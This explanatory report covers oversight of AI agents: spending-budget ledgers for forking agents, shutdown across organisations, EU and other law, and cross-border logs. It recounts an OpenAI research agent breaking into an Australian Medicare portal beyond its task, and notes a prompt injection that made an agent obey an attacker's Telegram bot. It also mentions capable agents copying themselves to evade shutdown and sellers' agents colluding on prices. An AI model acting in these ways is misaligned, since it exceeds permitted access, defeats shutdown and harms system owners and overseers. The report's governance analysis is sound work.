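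Like the regions, a deep tree can leave many small amounts of budget unused. One alternative is Progressive Risk Vesting, which Molly Wang proposed in 2026. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, it keeps a single risk budget for the whole tree and deducts from it only when a branch is about to do something irreversible. This should leave less of the budget unused, but a disconnected sub-agent may be unable to draw on it.

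### Agents that replace or copy themselves

Some agents can rewrite their own code and start new versions of themselves. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, from October 2026, Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two successors. If a platform checks each successor separately against the original limit, both pass, and together they can spend 200 units. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that earlier work divided budgets among branches. Their contribution is to keep the total fixed when agents are replaced, copied or restored from an earlier version.

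A central ledger enforces the rule

c + Σb ≤ G,

where G is the original grant, c is everything that any version has spent from it, and Σb is the sum of the budgets that the active agents still have. An agent that has spent 90 of its 100 units can pass on only 10 to its replacement. If it has spent 25 and splits into two successors, a step called forking, they share at most 75.

The ledger stops the old agent and activates its successors in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both versions able to pay, or neither. Restoring an earlier version after something has gone wrong (rollback) doesn't restore that version's budget. The ledger treats the restored agent as new and gives it only the budget that is left at that point.

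In this scheme, the original agent always stops when it forks. To keep working alongside its sub-agents, a purchasing agent would therefore have to continue as one of its own successors, with a share of the remaining budget. The prototype also lets only one active agent hold each type of permission at a time, so three sub-agents could not all have permission to request quotations. The mathematical model does allow this if the ledger counts the holders.

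Zhu and Wang prove that their rule holds under ten assumptions. One is that every protected action passes through the gate, which is the same as the reference monitor's always-invoked condition. Others are that the ledger lists every agent's parent, that nobody rewrites its records, and that it processes all changes in a single order.

Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. It decided all of them correctly through two different interfaces. A simplified rule that checked each successor separately got 29 right, and one of its three mistakes was to let successors duplicate a budget. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote the simplified rule themselves, so the result shows that separate checks can fail but not how often they would fail in practice. They also interrupted a replacement at 16 different points, and after every restart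 exactly one of the two versions was active.

Another test used two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, the prototype activated one changed copy and refused a further action by the original. The trial was limited because the researchers supplied the change to the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, so the system didn't evolve on its own. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends a request, which a real deployment would need to do.

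The tests did not cover a ledger spread over several machines. Zhu and Wang's design requires a current answer from the ledger for every protected action, and refuses the action if the agent can't get one. This protects the limit but stops agents that are cut off from the ledger.

A company could probably combine their ledger with regional shares by giving each region its own ledger and grant, with the grants adding up to the cap. Agents in a region that was cut off could then keep working within its grant. This would also limit the damage if an order to revoke their permissions didn't reach them. With the shares from the earlier example, the agents in Asia could spend at most another $10,000.

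## Who can oversee agents that act across organisations and countries?

An organisation can register, inspect and stop the agents it runs, wherever they act, but it has much less power over other organisations' agents that they deal with. A government whose law covers an agent may still be unable to read its logs or switch it off if the logs and the program are in another country. Mavračić is therefore partly right about borders. Oversight continues across them, but it is split among several bodies, none of which can oversee everything alone.

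### Three tiers of common rules

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share a set of rules, which they either negotiated or accepted from a marketplace or platform. In open environments, agents meet on public networks with no common authority.

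The factory's purchasing agent could pass through all three tiers in a morning. It might start three sub-agents on the factory's own servers, then negotiate on an online marketplace whose terms bind every buyer and seller. Finally, it might find another supplier in a public directory and exchange messages with an agent that nobody has vouched for.

| | One organisation | Shared rules | Open environment |
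|---|---|---|---|
| Who can register an agent | The organisation | The marketplace, for agents that take part | Its operator, if it chooses to |
| Who can inspect it | The organisation | Its operator; the marketplace sees only what passes between participants | Its operator; others see only their own dealings with it |
| Who can stop it | The organisation | Its operator; the marketplace can exclude it | Its operator; others can only refuse to deal with it or cut off a service it needs |

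An agent can move to another tier without its operator noticing. A company may build a customer-service agent for human customers, but once a customer sends their own agent, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues also describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which a prompt injection made an OpenClaw agent accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram.

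Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. Organisations with customer-facing agents usually restricted them tightly. Many of the failures their report describes in open environments are therefore predictions.

#### Shutting down a group of agents

Recursive shutdown, in which a stopped agent signals its sub-agents to stop too, works well in the first tier. The factory controls all the agents in this tier, so it can also give each one a time limit in case the signal fails.

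On the marketplace, the factory can stop only its own side of a negotiation. The marketplace can suspend the supplier's agent from trading there, but the agent may keep running on the supplier's servers and do business elsewhere.

In an open environment, nobody has to obey a shutdown signal. A very capable agent could, in the extreme case, copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. Reid and colleagues conclude that no party could enforce a shutdown once such agents had spread. A company can reduce the risk beforehand by capping an agent's spending or using a less capable model.

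A more ordinary failure, such as a faulty tool that thousands of agents have downloaded, would also require many operators to act together. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought these operators together. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone else's business to contain a failure.

### Does the law demand continuous oversight?

Mavračić claims that the EU AI Act and the NIST framework "demand" continuing oversight of what AI systems actually do. The claim is broadly true of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, although those rules do not apply yet. It is wrong about the NIST framework, which is voluntary.

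The Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, while the factory's purchasing agent probably would not. Five articles matter most here.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 2 | The Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU |
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
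| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure |
| 26 | Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant |

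Articles 26 and 72 apply to systems in operation, so a company could not satisfy them with policies and risk assessments alone. But no article requires companies to check every action. Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risks. A company that blocks some actions, samples others and investigates complaints might well comply.

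Article 26 also has a gap for rented agents. A deployer has to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so it may have little to keep if a vendor runs the agent and keeps the logs.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules therefore did not yet apply in December 2026.

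NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends that organisations monitor their systems in production and plan how to respond to incidents. This supports Mavračić's view of good oversight. A contract could oblige a company to follow the framework, but the framework itself imposes no duty or penalty.

#### Singapore, the United States and China

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is also guidance. It advises organisations to limit risks through design, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly.

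In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, covering subjects that include security and identity. Common standards could help a supplier's software recognise the factory's agent, but the initiative doesn't oblige either company to adopt them.

China has binding rules on AI, though they are not specific to business agents. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would hardly affect a factory's internal purchasing agent. If a foreign service breaks the measures, the internet regulator can ask other bodies to block it or take other technical action against it. Rules on services that imitate human interaction followed on 15 July 2026.

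### One agent in three countries

Suppose a company in Singapore runs a hiring agent on servers in the United States. A woman in France applies for a job at the company's sales office in Lyon. The agent ranks her last, the office rejects her, and she complains that the ranking was unfair. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, oversight of the agent would work roughly as follows.

| Authorities in | Does their law apply? | Can they obtain the logs? | Can they stop the agent? |
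|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes, because the Lyon office uses the ranking | They can demand them, but may depend on the company to deliver them | They can forbid the office to use the ranking, but cannot reach the servers |
| Singapore | Data protection law does; the framework for agents is only guidance | Probably, because the company is there | They can order the company to stop using personal data unlawfully |
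| United States | Mainly laws on access to data and computer crime | A court can order the cloud provider to hand them over in a criminal case | A court or the cloud provider could shut down the servers, but the company could move the agent |

France has the clearest law, but the company's headquarters and computers are elsewhere. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who has to give the authorities access to any logs the provider controls. If the company that uses the agent holds the logs, the authorities have to get them from that company. Its office in Lyon makes this much easier, because French authorities have someone to question and fine.

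If there were no Lyon office and a manager in Singapore read the ranking to fill a job there, it would be doubtful that anyone had used the output in the EU, even though the applicant lived in France.

French authorities could protect applicants in France by banning the use of the agent's rankings in Lyon, without having to switch the agent off everywhere. But that ban wouldn't prevent harm that can be done without a local office, such as an agent in Singapore publishing the woman's application online.

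### Logs that cannot cross a border

The hiring agent's log contains the woman's employment history and perhaps details about her health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of such data to other countries. A company can usually transfer it only if the European Commission has recognised the other country's protection as adequate, or if the company provides safeguards such as standard contract terms. The GDPR also requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. A central platform in Singapore that copied every log in full could therefore break EU law.

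Some laws conflict directly. The American CLOUD Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify a transfer unless an international agreement supports it. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving foreign courts or police any data stored in China without official approval. A cloud provider that stores a log in China could therefore receive an American order that it cannot obey without breaking Chinese law.

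Governments have created faster ways to get data from foreign providers in criminal cases. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The United States has agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia that let authorities send orders directly to providers in cases of serious crime. These powers would not help a regulator with the woman's complaint about an unfair ranking.

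Even when logs can cross a border, they may be hard to match. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation records its own side of an interaction, often under its own names for the agents. They recommend that organisations share a system of identities and each sign their own records. An organisation that signs a record can't later deny that it vouched for it, though the signature doesn't prove that the recorded event took place.

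A company can also leave the full logs where they are and send a central team only what it needs, such as the agent's identifier, the time and the gate's decision. Investigators would then request the full records of a few suspicious cases. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. This approach suits known kinds of fraud, but signs of a new kind may appear only in the details that were not shared.

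### The Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent in the United States broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It was an internal agent assigned to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament in November.

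The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

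Most dates in the table come from the tabled documents. The date of the report to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The date of the first questions to OpenAI comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting.

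| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What the Australian government could see |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | A record of the agent's run, which nobody had yet recognised as a breach | Requests to its own server, apparently without anyone noticing |
| By 12 August | The breach, which its security team had documented after a review of past runs | Still only its server's own records |
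| 10 September | The findings of its review, which it emailed to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | An unread email in a public inbox |
| 11 September | No reply yet | The email, which staff found in a daily check |
| 14–15 September | No reply yet | Early results of its own checks, then a report to the Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | No reply yet | The prime minister's office learned of the breach |
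| 22 September | The agency's first questions | OpenAI's account and its own findings, but not yet OpenAI's answers |

The email came 84 days after the breach. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI had the record but did not know what it contained. Better monitoring could have shortened this period, but not the remaining 29 or more days, when the company knew about the breach and did not tell the government. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

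The government also lost time because Services Australia took another 12 days to ask OpenAI for details, even though the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Asianet Newsable reports.

Only OpenAI could read the agent's transcript and stop it, and only Services Australia could repair the server and judge how sensitive the files were. Before 10 September, the government could have discovered the breach only by noticing strange activity on its own portal, which Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes as a dated legacy system.

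Early public statements were also incomplete. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". One of them belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent had tried to get non-public data there, according to a timeline Information Age published after the documents came out.

Rules like the EU's for high-risk systems would probably not have covered this agent, because research into medical spending is not a high-risk use. Laws against computer crime fit the case better. But Australia's agreement with the United States does not allow orders that target American companies, so to get OpenAI's own logs, investigators would probably have had to use a slower route or rely on the company to cooperate. The Australian government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A duty to send a preliminary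 warning to a monitored inbox within a few days would deal with most of the delay after 12 August.

### Who could see more?

Several kinds of organisation already see agents from many companies at once.

A model provider handles the text that goes into and comes out of its models, so it can see agents that an employer never registered and stop them by refusing further requests. It can't see whether a payment arrived, and it can't see agents that run downloaded models. Even with full access to its own records, a provider may take a long time to find a problem. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

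When agents from different companies deal with each other, each model provider may also see only part of the exchange. Suppose three providers supply 40%, 30% and 20% of all agents, and the remaining 10% run local models. If three companies in a deal choose their agents' models independently, the chance that one provider serves all three agents is 0.4³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³, or about 10%. In the other 90% of deals, no provider sees the whole exchange.

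A cloud provider sees accounts, computing use and network connections, so it notices large deployments more easily than small ones. It can suspend a customer's account, but it usually has no reason to read what the customer's agents write, and encryption may prevent it.

The services that agents use, such as banks, shops and government portals, see every agent that comes to them, whichever model it runs on or country it comes from, and can refuse a request before it takes effect. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks involved recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase, though the bank still doesn't know what the cardholder told the agent to buy.

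Marketplaces can detect patterns that no participant would find in its own logs. Reid and colleagues give the example of sellers' agents that learn to raise prices together without exchanging a message. They cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software. That software did not use language models, but agents could produce the same effect. A marketplace that compares all sellers' prices could detect the pattern and suspend the agents involved.

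With shared registries, people harmed by an agent could look up whom to contact. The technical standards for agents' identities are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but no widely trusted body issues the identities. The web once had a similar problem with security certificates, which the organisation Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing them free and automatically. A registry for agents would also have to stop one operator from posing as many. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

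Malicious operators will not register voluntarily. A registry would help against them only if banks, shops and portals turned away unregistered agents, which would also exclude many harmless ones.

States can compel companies to register agents, keep logs and report incidents, but only within the reach of their own laws. Cooperation between states can extend that reach. Reid and colleagues compare this to aviation, where a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine despite involving two national regulators, because both follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. No equivalent body exists for AI agents. Sharing incident reports would be an easier start. Public databases mostly record failures already in the news, and companies have reasons not to disclose the others.

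The services agents use look most promising for preventing harm, because they control the point where an action takes effect. Model providers are better placed to discover agents that nobody knew about. Only states can make a service or model provider tell a victim in another country.

#### What a wider view would cost

An organisation that could read every agent's log would know companies' prices, their negotiating limits and their job applicants' histories. If it also sold agents, it could learn its competitors' plans or cut off their access. A government with the same logs could track journalists and political opponents through the agents that book their travel and answer their email. Requiring every agent to have a verified human owner would make fake identities harder to create but would also end anonymous use.

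Concentrating oversight in a single provider also means that each mistake affects more organisations. If the provider wrongly classifies a common task as dangerous, it may stop that task at thousands of companies at once.

Splitting the information reduces these risks. Operators could keep the full logs, a registry could hold the owners' names, and an investigator could need a court's permission to connect the two. Getting permission would be slow, so this arrangement suits investigations better than emergencies. In an emergency, a bank or portal can refuse an agent without learning who owns it.

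How much privacy is worth giving up depends on the harm. To detect sellers' agents that raise prices together, someone has to compare data from many companies, although that data may only need to include prices. Dealing with the Medicare breach did not require a body that could see everything, because OpenAI and Services Australia together had most of the relevant records from the first day. But neither understood its own records or talked to the other in time.

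### Can anyone be held responsible?

Even with complete records, someone still has to decide who is responsible for the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that assigning responsibility becomes impossible once agents are autonomous enough. Their theorem concerns people and AI agents who influence one another in a loop. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a physician, who sends updates back to the diagnostic model.

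The argument has five premises:

1. Only those whose actions affected an outcome can bear responsibility for it. For some outcomes, these are only the members of the loop.
2. Nobody's share of responsibility may exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
3. At least one member's share must be more than trivial.
4. The shares must add up to 100%.
5. The more autonomous the AI agents are, the less anyone in the loop can foresee. If Λ is the autonomy of the least autonomous AI agent in the loop, nobody's foresight exceeds 1 − Λ.

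An agent's autonomy here is the share of its actions that a person would not approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's, with both measured from 0 to 1. In the hospital example, the diagnostic model scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and the treatment model scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175, so Λ is 0.175.

In a loop with n members, the shares can add up to at most n(1 − Λ). This is less than 1 whenever

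Λ > 1 − 1/n,

and the threshold on the right is what the paper calls the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three it is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, the three members can bear at most 3 × 0.3 = 90% of the responsibility, and the other 10% belongs to nobody.

The arithmetic is correct, and the contradiction doesn't need the third premise. But the fifth premise does not follow from the further assumptions about how agents behave that the paper uses to try to prove it. The proof shows that members of the loop have little information about the outcome, but this doesn't mean they must give it a low probability. Someone with no information about a hidden coin toss can still give heads a 50% chance. For a fully autonomous agent, the paper's limit would be zero. A formula in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, which the main result leaves out.

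The second premise causes trouble even without AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 10% chance of causing a crash, and does cause one. Under this premise he could bear at most 10% of the responsibility, although nobody else contributed. The premises therefore conflict even when only one person is involved, which also undermines the paper's claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold.

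Tibebu and Shemtaga offer little evidence that real systems are near the threshold. None of their three main examples crosses it. The hospital's score is far below it. A group of trading agents reaches 0.621 and crosses the threshold only after the researchers raise the agents' autonomy. A government office has no loop because officials review the AI's work without feeding anything back. Simulations of 3,000 artificial groups matched the formulas, but Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that these test only the paper's internal consistency.

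The paper also says that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. But under its definitions, transparency lowers an agent's autonomy because others can infer more of what the agent believes. Better records could therefore bring a group back below the threshold.

The argument still holds in a narrower case, where a legal system divides all responsibility among individuals and caps each share by what that individual could foresee. Some harm would then have no one to answer for it. The paper accepts that the problem disappears if a group can be responsible together. Courts already allow this through joint and several liability, under which each defendant may have to pay for all of a harm that several caused together. The Medicare breach did not require group responsibility, since one company ran the agent and told Information Age that its models "took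 actions we did not intend".
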